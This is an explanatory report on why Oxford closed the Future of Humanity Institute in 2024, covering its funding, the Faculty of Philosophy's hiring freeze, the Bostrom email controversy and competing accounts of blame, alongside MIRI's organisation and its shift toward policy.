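# The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute and the change of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

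## What were the two institutes, and how were they organised?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were two of the first organisations to study the danger that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. FHI was a research institute in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. MIRI is an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, after years of conflict between the institute and the Faculty. MIRI had been known for its technical research, but that year it put public communication and policy first, which its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called a major shift in focus. MIRI also closed its best-known research team in 2024.

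A few terms recur in the work of both institutes. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed billions would not count if civilisation later recovered. A permanent worldwide tyranny might count. *Superintelligence* is machine intelligence far beyond the human level. *Alignment research* is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *AI governance* covers the laws, agreements and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

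### An institute inside a philosophy faculty

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it went to Bostrom's project, enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). The money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across Oxford's departments.

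FHI belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy, its *host faculty*, which is the department that employs an institute's staff and controls its hiring and accounts. In the early years FHI also shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened in 2003 and had a related interest in how people should respond to radical change.

Most of what outsiders know about life at FHI comes from people who worked there. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the fullest account, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), as the institute closed. He describes it as something like an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough's article relies largely on interviews with former staff. Oxford answered his detailed questions with a three-sentence statement.

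Bostrom wanted researchers who could work where no settled method existed, and he tried to spare them ordinary academic duties. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals eased over the years. In return, staff accepted *fixed-term contracts*, which end on a set date unless the employer renews them. Researchers had less freedom at first. FHI then had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and academics from outside the institute sat on the panels that appointed them. The team used its first major project, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, as cover to pursue the questions it cared about more. Sandberg recalls having to take on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

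Sandberg also gives the most detailed figures for FHI's early funding. The Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, then £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on the effects of future technology. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on the risk that one error could hit many insurers at once because they relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes. Private individuals gave about £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg puts the shares for 2005 to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100% without the public research grants that FHI also won, which suggests that they cover its main backers and not its full income.

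The Oxford Martin School's own pages give different dates for the end of its direct funding. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The two separate grants in Sandberg's account probably explain most of the gap.

FHI received larger donations after the success of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy became its most important funder. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), when the first general grant was made, FHI was spending about £1 million a year and had unrestricted reserves of about £327,000, enough for roughly four months at that rate. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million, including £1 million to raise the reserves above a year's spending. In 2018 it and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, promised up to £13.3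 million more, the largest donation in the Faculty's history.

FHI's main intellectual contribution was to make existential risk a subject that academics could work on. Bostrom had set out the concept in a 2002 paper, before the institute existed. FHI added a conference and a book on global catastrophic risks in 2008, and it developed methods for reasoning about disasters that have never happened. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, for instance, pointed out that when a calculation puts the chance of a catastrophe, such as an accident at a particle accelerator, extremely low, the chance of a mistake in the theory or the arithmetic can be larger than the calculated probability. A tiny figure may therefore be much less reassuring than it seems. *Superintelligence* began as a chapter of a general book on existential risk. It became a bestseller and took the argument about self-improving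 AI to readers far outside philosophy. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start one of the early research groups on AI governance. It grew into the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become a separate organisation.

It is hard to tell from these sources how much of the credit belongs to FHI. Sandberg himself says that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, rated *Superintelligence* as FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. His assessment was not fully independent, since FHI staff reviewed the page before publication and FHI counts a 2015 paper by Beckstead among its key works. But it was critical in places, as Open Philanthropy thought that a substantial fraction of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom alone, and that he gave junior researchers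 relatively little guidance.

### A charity with its own board

MIRI is five years older than FHI and began with a very different aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July 2000. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that this assumption was false and that a machine could be far more intelligent than people without sharing their values. The institute turned most of its research towards that problem. It took its present name in 2013.

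In April 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors could deduct their gifts. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 describe it as a nonprofit corporation registered in Georgia and operating in California.

Contributions made up at least 95% of MIRI's revenue in every year from 2014 to 2021, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Its revenue grew from $0.9 million in 2010 to $7.8 million in 2020, then jumped to $25.6 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy was also a major donor to MIRI. By July 2022 it had given more than $14.7 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $900,000, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference entry on the EA Forum. The forum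 is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. The word "alignment" came into use a decade or more after that work began. From 2013 to 2018 MIRI's research centred on what it called *agent foundations*, mathematical research on what goals, decisions and self-reference mean for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In textbook theories of rational choice, the reasoner usually stands outside the problem and has unlimited time to think. A real machine cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, and it may have to predict its own future versions or other agents that are reasoning about it.

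One example of MIRI's research is its work on logical uncertainty, the question of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to any statement that follows from the axioms and 0 to any that contradicts them, which doesn't help a reasoner who has not found the proof. "Logical Induction" (2016), whose primary author was the MIRI mathematician Scott Garrabrant, set out a general method for assigning probabilities to statements before they are proved or refuted. MIRI's *Our Team* page also lists "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper on how to design a system that does not resist correction by its operators. In 2024 MIRI launched a different kind of programme, *technical governance research*, on technical questions in AI policy, such as how governments could verify an agreement to halt AI development.

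### Who controlled the staff, the contracts and the money

The two institutes had close ties, though they had very little in common legally or administratively. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference, and the online forum LessWrong grew out of his essays and, in part, FHI's group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. By the late 2010s the institutes shared a major funder.

| | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A unit of Oxford University | A nonprofit corporation |
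| Employer of the staff | The University, through the Faculty of Philosophy | MIRI |
| Who could sign a contract | University officers and those to whom they delegated | MIRI's own officers |
| Who held the money | The University, in an account within the Faculty | MIRI |
| Who could end a team | The Faculty, by not renewing contracts; the University, by closing the institute | MIRI's management and board |

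FHI's researchers were university employees, and new hires had to fit Oxford's pay structure even if a donor was willing to pay more. Contracts with outsiders needed an authorised signature. Under Oxford's current published rules, the Vice-Chancellor and the Registrar may sign any type of contract, and a few other officers may sign particular types; the Executive Director of Research Services, for example, handles research agreements. These officers can delegate their authority, but the director of a research institute does not have it automatically. Oxford's *Contract management guidelines* add that permission to sign a contract is separate from permission to commit money, so one agreement may need two people's approval. The rules may have differed in detail in FHI's day. Raising outside money did not exempt an institute from them. An older copy of the Oxford University Gazette's *Financial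 Regulations* covers university employees even where research grants pay their salaries.

Donors who wanted to support FHI therefore usually gave to Oxford. When Open Philanthropy recommended £323,646 for Dafoe's research at the institute, Good Ventures named the University of Oxford as the recipient. But in November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, according to a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*. This arrangement resembles *fiscal sponsorship*, in which an established charity receives and manages money for a project that has no legal entity of its own.

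An outside charity could pay some of FHI's bills, but it could not create a post at Oxford. This was a serious limit because the 2018 donation consisted of £6 million up front and further funds earmarked for recruitment. FHI needed the Faculty's permission to hire, and from 2020 the Faculty froze new hiring and fundraising, with occasional negotiated exceptions. Sandberg reports that much of the donation remained unspent.

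Fixed-term contracts also made the institute easy to close, because the Faculty could let them run out without dismissing anyone. The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website says that the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford's statement to Ough confirms the closure but does not name the person or committee responsible.

MIRI held the same powers itself. According to its accounts, management and the board may spend money without donor restrictions at their discretion, and at the end of 2025 that covered all but about $195,000 of its $12.4 million in net assets. The tax filing for 2022 lists five directors. Two of them, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the chief executive, were also paid employees, and the other three were unpaid. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023 without joining the board, and Yudkowsky became its chair,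 which MIRI said reflected the weight his views already carried. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund it, in addition to the research that MIRI funded as a whole. No university could freeze MIRI's hiring or let its contracts lapse, but its researchers depended on donors and on the confidence of a few leaders, who could stop a line of work without outside approval.

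## How did the Future of Humanity Institute come to close?

### The institute at its largest

FHI was at its high point in the years just before the pandemic. It had the two large grants from Open Philanthropy, made in 2017 and 2018, and the second was meant to last three years. Its researchers had also won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on the risks of powerful technologies. Sandberg also lists a €2 million European Research Council award for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty.

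The 2018 grant supported work on AI, biosecurity and *macrostrategy*, the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. According to Open Philanthropy, its largest parts would let FHI recruit for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and attract and keep researchers in biosecurity and AI governance. The training programme opened that year as the Research Scholars Programme. FHI had often found that job applicants were too attached to narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their work to other people's. The programme therefore employed promising young researchers for two years so that they could learn from the institute and join in its discussions. The Oxford Martin School announced that the grant would pay the programme's costs until 2021 and fully fund up to eight graduate students.

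By October 2019 FHI had filled its Oxford office, Littlegate House. Around 40 staff shared it with interns, summer fellows and academic visitors, and some people had to stand at research meetings. Researchers could form their own subgroups and run them with wide autonomy.

Staff already knew the institute's position was weak. In 2019 they made a shared list of things that could destroy FHI and voted on the entries, one of them told Ough for *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of his book on people who try to prevent catastrophes. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically named the hiring freeze. FHI's own accounts date the freeze to 2020, so staff may have seen it coming, smaller restrictions may have already begun, or Ough's source may have misremembered the year.

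### How the freeze worked

According to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the Faculty of Philosophy imposed the freeze on hiring and fundraising. Ough attributes the freeze to the University, dates it to late 2020 and reports that it came as a shock to the institute.

FHI was much more exposed to a hiring freeze than a department with permanent staff, which shrinks only as people retire or resign. It gave people contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing a university employee was practically impossible, so FHI chose short contracts to let it take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who didn't fit. He roughly estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired when their first contracts ran out. This turnover did little harm as long as new people kept arriving.

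A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how fast FHI would shrink without recruitment. If 40 people have contracts that last two and a half years on average, about 16 contracts end in the first year. If 30% of those people stay, about 11 leave. At the same rate, about 21 of the 40 remain after two years, a loss of almost half the staff. The real numbers must have been different, because several senior researchers stayed for well over a decade and other people resigned before their contracts ended.

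The Research Scholars Programme was especially vulnerable because its posts lasted only two years and it depended on regularly appointing new scholars, which FHI could not do under the freeze. Sandberg most regrets the loss of the junior researchers, but lead researchers left too. The AI governance team left in 2021, and Cotton-Barratt resigned in August of that year.

By June 2022 FHI's staff had fallen back to its 2017 size, according to Ough, who does not give the number. The freeze cannot explain all of this fall, because the governance team left as a group and took its posts with it. But Sandberg says that this team, too, left to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

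### Money that FHI could not use

FHI sometimes had trouble accepting money as well as spending it. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at the institute that produced analysis for officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The University would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it was to pay outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that academic grant processing was too slow for such a crisis, and that he came to worry about the same problem with other risks FHI studied.

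Open Philanthropy went on supporting FHI after the freeze began. The funder's Open Philanthropy database lists eight grants to the institute, worth about $20.4 million in all. Five of them account for most of the money:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 committed by January 2021 | AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, with much of the money for recruitment |
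| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Hiring future research scholars |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 over two years | Programmes for early-career researchers |
| November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration, through an outside charity |

Open Philanthropy recommended that the grant for early-career researchers go to FHI through the University, which seems inconsistent with a complete ban on fundraising. The grant was presumably one of the negotiated exceptions, but FHI could make little use of it without permission to appoint the researchers.

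Nobody seems to have published a firm figure for how much of the 2018 grant FHI never spent. Sandberg says only that it was a large part, which he attributes to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity to process appointments and its later freeze on them. An anonymous online commenter on Sandberg's report wrote that FHI had at least £10 million or so in the bank in 2020, but supported this only with the totals of the 2017 and 2018 grants. The figure is almost certainly too high as an estimate of what was left of those grants.

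The reason is that the £13.3 million promised in 2018 was a ceiling, and much of it depended on successful hiring. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had raised the ceiling slightly, to £13.4 million, but had committed only $12.25 million, which was between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of the time. By then FHI had paid for more than two years of work, including the period when its staff was largest. So even if Oxford had received all the committed money, the unspent balance of this grant must have been well below £10 million. About £4 million more had never been committed. Sandberg's "large part" may include both the unspent balance and the uncommitted money.

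The commitments had also almost stopped growing before the freeze. An earlier version of the grant page, from Good Ventures, lists them as $12.07 million in September 2019, so they rose by less than $200,000 in the next 16 months. Perhaps FHI had already made most of the appointments it could get approved. This would fit Sandberg's remark that senior researchers from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to hire, and that the rules also excluded people without a conventional academic background.

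Supporters could also give to FHI indirectly through the Future of Humanity Foundation, a charity that existed partly to support the institute. It joined the official register on 23 November 2020, according to Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation*. It stayed small, with an income of £270,351 and spending of £72,821 in the year to March 2022, according to its register entry, the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*.

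### Trajan House and the collapse of FTX

FHI left Littlegate House during the pandemic and from 2021 was based in Trajan House, a former school on Mill Street. Its neighbours there were the Centre for Effective Altruism, several other nonprofits and the Global Priorities Institute, which, like FHI, belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. They had similar interests, and the building's designers hoped that everyone would mix over lunch. But senior staff came in less often than before, and cardboard boxes stood unopened in the offices for months. Regulations also prevented FHI's staff from using the building's nap room.

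Research continued. Robert Long led a new programme on digital minds, studying what it would mean for ethics and policy if AI systems could be sentient. FHI staff helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks.

The administration was in a worse state. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts at FHI, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time, according to Bostrom. Carrick Flynn, another former member of the operations staff, wrote in the discussion of Sandberg's report that he had been there and that this was true. He added that such efforts had harmed the operations staff's health and family lives, and sometimes their careers. Singh left in June 2022. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

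For a few months Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, seemed to be a new source of money. He was planning large donations for work on humanity's long-term future. Over the summer of 2022 many people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were based. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, remembered a buoyant mood. Toby Ord was reportedly one of the few reluctant to get involved.

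FTX then collapsed in November 2022 (Ough misdates this to October), and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers. The team that ran the company's charitable fund resigned on 10 November, as Nick Beckstead and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022). Beckstead had earlier investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI, so the institute had close links with the fund. Ough does not report that FHI itself received money from FTX. He says that FHI lost hope and reputation, as did the rest of the effective altruism movement. By this time FHI's seminars were tailing off, and Hammond felt that the institute was dying slowly.

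### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023, Sandberg posted on Twitter a document by Bostrom titled "Apology for an Old Email". Bostrom had sent the email in 1996, when he was 23, to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group that hoped to transform human biology and lifespans through technology. The group was discussing offensive ways of speaking. As an example of a blunt statement, Bostrom made a demeaning generalisation about the intelligence of Black people and said that he thought it was true. He also used a racial slur to describe how most people would understand such a sentence. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

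Émile P. Torres had found the email. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, but had become one of its critics. When Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish the email, he published it himself with a new apology.

In the apology Bostrom completely repudiated the email. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and basic healthcare was deeply unfair and led to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in skills and cognitive capacity. He did not rule out that genes might also contribute to differences between groups, and said the question was outside his expertise. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology. One former colleague called it insensitive and told Ough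 that the email and the argument over the apology had further damaged the institute's reputation.

The University suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work connected with FHI. This left the institute without a director when its future was already in doubt. Staff asked the University what would happen to them. According to Ough's sources, the University refused to discuss this with them because such matters were for the director. A former colleague described Bostrom as "an extreme stickler for rules", so he presumably did not try to get around the ban.

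The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour. In August 2023 a representative of the University told him that it did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it accepted his January apology as sincere. He returned to his duties about seven months after the email became public.

### The rescue plans

FHI's senior staff had been looking for a way out for much of this period, and others in Oxford had also considered its options. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* (2024), an online discussion of the closure, recalled being consulted for a review of FHI's position in Oxford and its options before the controversy over Bostrom's email. The commenter wrote that relations with the Faculty and the University were already highly dysfunctional by the time of the review.

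In one attempt to gain more autonomy without moving, FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to make the case to Oxford's Vice-Chancellor. FHI staff told Ough that the University did not take this well, and the freeze continued.

Another plan was for Bostrom to keep directing the research while a chief executive ran FHI. This might have addressed complaints about administration, but nothing came of it, and Ough does not explain why. The freeze was probably one obstacle, since an outside candidate would have needed the Faculty's permission. A chief executive also would not have controlled the contracts or the money, which would have stayed with the Faculty and the University.

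FHI therefore also considered changing its host. Oxford's colleges are self-governing and employ their own staff, so a college might have offered the researchers posts outside the Faculty of Philosophy. Ough mentions the idea but does not name a college or say how far it went. Talks about a transfer to the Faculty of Physics seem to have been more serious. The transfer would have kept FHI inside the University but under different administrators. Neither move happened, and FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer to Physics. Ough cites no document or named witness to support this suspicion, and Oxford's brief statement to him does not mention the talks.

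The last possibility was to leave Oxford, as the AI governance team had done in 2021. This was the only plan that did not require another part of the University to take FHI in, but the staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, as new rules and procedures accumulated. Leaving would probably have been easier then, because FHI still had a large staff and a funder eager to help it grow, although the University held its money and would have had to agree on what to do with the grants. By 2023 most of the people who could have sustained an independent institute had left.

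A smaller alternative formed outside the University, while FHI itself stayed within it. According to a comment on Sandberg's report, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company Bostrom later joined, had been on the companies register since August 2023.

### The last months

In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler were still there. Bostrom told Ough that he had expected a slow end, in which the Faculty would let FHI "bleed out".

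In March 2024 a university IT worker came to Hammond's desk in Trajan House, told him that FHI was closing and said that he would have to give back his computer. Hammond said that he wasn't surprised to hear it from an IT worker, because it was typical of how people were communicating by then. Sandberg writes that the Faculty had announced in late 2023 that it would not renew contracts, so the staff probably knew that their jobs would end, but the closure of the institute itself may still have been news to some of them.

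Hammond and his colleagues left the building, and the University's staff forbade the other organisations in Trajan House to use the empty room. Bostrom was in the Alps at the time, working on a book. He later said that the news was a relief and he went back to work after receiving it.

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, nineteen years after it began as a three-year project funded by James Martin. Ord invited the remaining staff and some friends of the institute to a pub, the Holly Bush, for what they now call its wake. In a eulogy, he said FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. He then replaced the institute's website with a single page and a four-paragraph statement announcing the closure.

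## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford's public statements about the closure are short and give no specific reason. The University told The Oxford Times that it regularly considers how best to structure its research, that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue work in the field. It sent Ough the same three sentences. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports a different statement, in which a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement criticises FHI's research, its management or its director.

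The most specific reason comes second-hand from Bostrom, who told Ough that the University said it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This presumably means that it lacked the administrative staff and time. Bostrom asked whether the 1996 email had influenced the decision, and the University told him that it had not. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this account, but it did not confirm it to him.

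A lack of capacity is a plausible reason for restricting FHI in 2020, when it was close to its largest size, but a less convincing reason for closing it in 2024, when only a small group of researchers remained. Those researchers may still have been a burden, because FHI had lost most of its own administrators and the Faculty of Philosophy had to do the administrators' work. But the Faculty could evidently find room for an AI project that it wanted, because within four months of the closure Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab there, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI, but he gives no direct evidence for this, and a small new lab might need much less administration than FHI did.

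A fuller explanation has to cover both the freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020 and the decision in late 2023 to let the remaining contracts run out. Different people may have made these decisions, for different reasons. Almost all the evidence about either decision comes from people who worked at FHI or were friendly to it.

### Bureaucracy and hostility

Many former staff blame the Faculty and the University. Their best-known example involves a small grant that the funder had awarded and the University had accepted. Carrick Flynn, then on FHI's operations staff, still had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached the institute's account within the Faculty. One of FHI's administrators jokingly turned the number into a unit of work, "the Oxford", which Sandberg included in his history of the institute. Flynn confirmed the story in the online discussion of that history.

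At five minutes an email, this would take almost 26 hours, or more than three working days, not counting the wait for replies. The figure covers only one grant, and neither Sandberg nor Flynn says how many emails a similar grant took elsewhere in Oxford, or whether FHI's own habits added to the total.

Slow administration can explain why FHI struggled to spend its money and why its staff were worn out. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that the institute also lost a new hire because of it. But it can't explain the freeze by itself, because someone had to decide to impose one. Every former employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and several other measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. Flynn wrote that Oxford had killed FHI. Bostrom told Ough that by 2019 or 2020 the new rules and procedures seemed intended "to throw sand into the gears". He was milder in a statement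 to *The Guardian*, which The Oxford Times also quoted, describing a growing "pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy".

Three anonymous people have guessed at why Oxford might have wanted to harm one of its best-known institutes, but none of them is known to have taken part in the decisions. A former staff member wondered whether other academics were jealous of FHI's status. An academic from another department had the impression that the Faculty's philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected personal grudges.

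Several former staff said that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Timpson declined Ough's request for comment. The change of chair could help explain the freeze two years later. But FHI also received its largest grant and opened the Research Scholars Programme in 2018, so any new chair would have faced a sudden increase in its demands on the Faculty.

Commenting on Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell called a freeze on fundraising extremely unusual and hoped to learn the reason for such hostility. An anonymous commenter asked instead what problems at FHI could have led the Faculty to take such an unusual step, and why nobody resolved them over the next two or three years. Both responses are reasonable. The Faculty presumably had a strong reason, since it gave up income by stopping a well-funded institute from raising money, but we can't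 tell from this whether the reason was fair.

The hiring freeze seems to have been aimed at FHI in particular. A researcher who worked there from late 2021 recalled that the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same Faculty, could still recruit when FHI could not. Many universities stopped hiring in 2020 to save money during the pandemic, but this does not explain FHI's freeze well, because FHI had donors' money to pay its researchers and the restrictions lasted for years.

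### FHI's dealings with the Faculty

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh puts much more of the blame on the institute. He managed FHI's administration for four years from 2011 and later became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that he would expect the biggest single cause of the closure to be "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in managing the relationship. Ough also quotes him as saying that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

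His main example concerns the Faculty's head of administration, whom FHI's staff regarded as a petty tyrant when Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do and work out how to do it. Nearly everything was possible, although FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or inform someone who needed to know. These omissions had been creating extra work for the administrator. After the meetings began, he often worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines, and once helped on a public holiday when a researcher's wife was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

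This is good evidence that cooperation was possible in the early 2010s, but weaker evidence about 2020, when Ó hÉigeartaigh had left and FHI was several times larger. He accepts that both sides contributed to the breakdown, and that mutual resentment may have made it impossible to repair later. Flynn, who stresses the harm Oxford did, was at FHI in 2017, so the two men knew the relationship at different stages. Both could be right if years of avoidable friction had left the Faculty with little patience by the time FHI expanded.

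The recorded offences were small. The University criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI also bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. None of this would normally justify closing an institute. But an administrator who has to correct many such failures may reasonably expect more of them when the institute asks to hire more people, and may be slower to help when it wants an exception.

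Bostrom made little effort to prevent this. By all accounts, Ough writes, he spent little time on relations with the Faculty, and he guarded his time for undisturbed thinking. He usually spared researchers ordinary duties, which probably helped them work but also left few of them with any reason to get to know the people FHI depended on for appointments and money.

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism in his resignation letter of August 2021. He addressed it to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies, and he later showed it to Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who was unwilling to invest in communicating with staff. He also argued that FHI had suffered because Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the University. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped the letter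 would help FHI improve.

The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom considered it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The freeze was already in force, so the letter can't have caused it, but it may have helped to prolong it by giving the Faculty a senior insider's support for complaints about FHI's management. The letter is also the best evidence that some of FHI's leaders saw the problem while there was still time to act, since most other accounts date from after the closure.

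Sandberg concedes part of the argument, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. He adds that it made several serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the University because it misjudged how people would receive its messages, but he does not describe them. He also thinks FHI partly failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew. These admissions deserve some weight because Sandberg was loyal to FHI and blames the Faculty's bureaucracy for its decline.

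Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who has become a critic of FHI, thinks Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that something was wrong. She told Ough that stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a deeply political setting. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who admires much of Bostrom's work, thinks Bostrom's refusal to compromise protected FHI's intellectual independence, but that he also refused to compromise on many minor administrative matters where giving way would have done the research little or no harm.

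### The appeal to the Vice-Chancellor

FHI may have made matters worse by asking Open Philanthropy to press the Vice-Chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. FHI staff say the University did not take this well.

Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, bypassed the Faculty and sent the request to the University's most senior officer. Officials could have seen this as a donor trying to decide how Oxford governed one of its own institutes, even if Open Philanthropy only wanted its grant to be spent. This is a guess, because Ough's work includes no account of the exchange from anyone at Oxford or Open Philanthropy.

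Ough does not say when the approach was made. If it came before late 2020, it could have helped to cause the freeze. If it came afterwards, as seems more likely for a request prompted by FHI's lack of autonomy, it could only have hardened Oxford's position. Ough describes it after the freeze and before Cotton-Barratt's resignation, but his account is not strictly chronological at that point.

### A poor fit

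FHI and the Faculty also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The difference was smaller at first. According to Sandberg, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. As the pressure to publish eased, FHI produced less of the work that the Faculty valued.

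The same disagreement appeared on a small scale in the discussion of Sandberg's report. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed more than a dozen ideas for which he thought FHI deserved significant credit. Another commenter replied that an ordinary philosophy faculty would see this as very few papers for nearly two decades of work. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige but would, in the long run, add more to it than it had taken from it. A faculty deciding on contracts this year might not give much weight to that long-run benefit.

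A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathized with Oxford because the line between research and activism at FHI had become blurred. The commenter cited a proposal for a new national institute for biological security, which they thought did not belong in an academic institution. This is not a strong argument because, as someone else replied, social scientists at universities write policy recommendations all the time, many of them far more controversial.

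FHI's size probably caused more practical difficulty than its purpose did. Ough writes that FHI became larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He doesn't give a figure for the Faculty, and the comparison must depend on how one counts the many Oxford philosophers who hold college posts. But FHI would have strained the Faculty's administrators even if it was somewhat smaller than the Faculty.

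FHI's short contracts made this worse. If about 16 of them ended each year at the institute's peak, staff had to arrange about 16 extensions or replacements a year. Bostrom caricatured the Faculty's approach as hiring one person to teach ancient philosophy and then hiring another when that person retired 40 years later. At this rate, 40 philosophers would require only one appointment a year. Real faculties also employ postdocs and temporary lecturers, so the true difference was smaller, but it was still large enough to make "operational bandwidth" a serious concern at FHI's peak.

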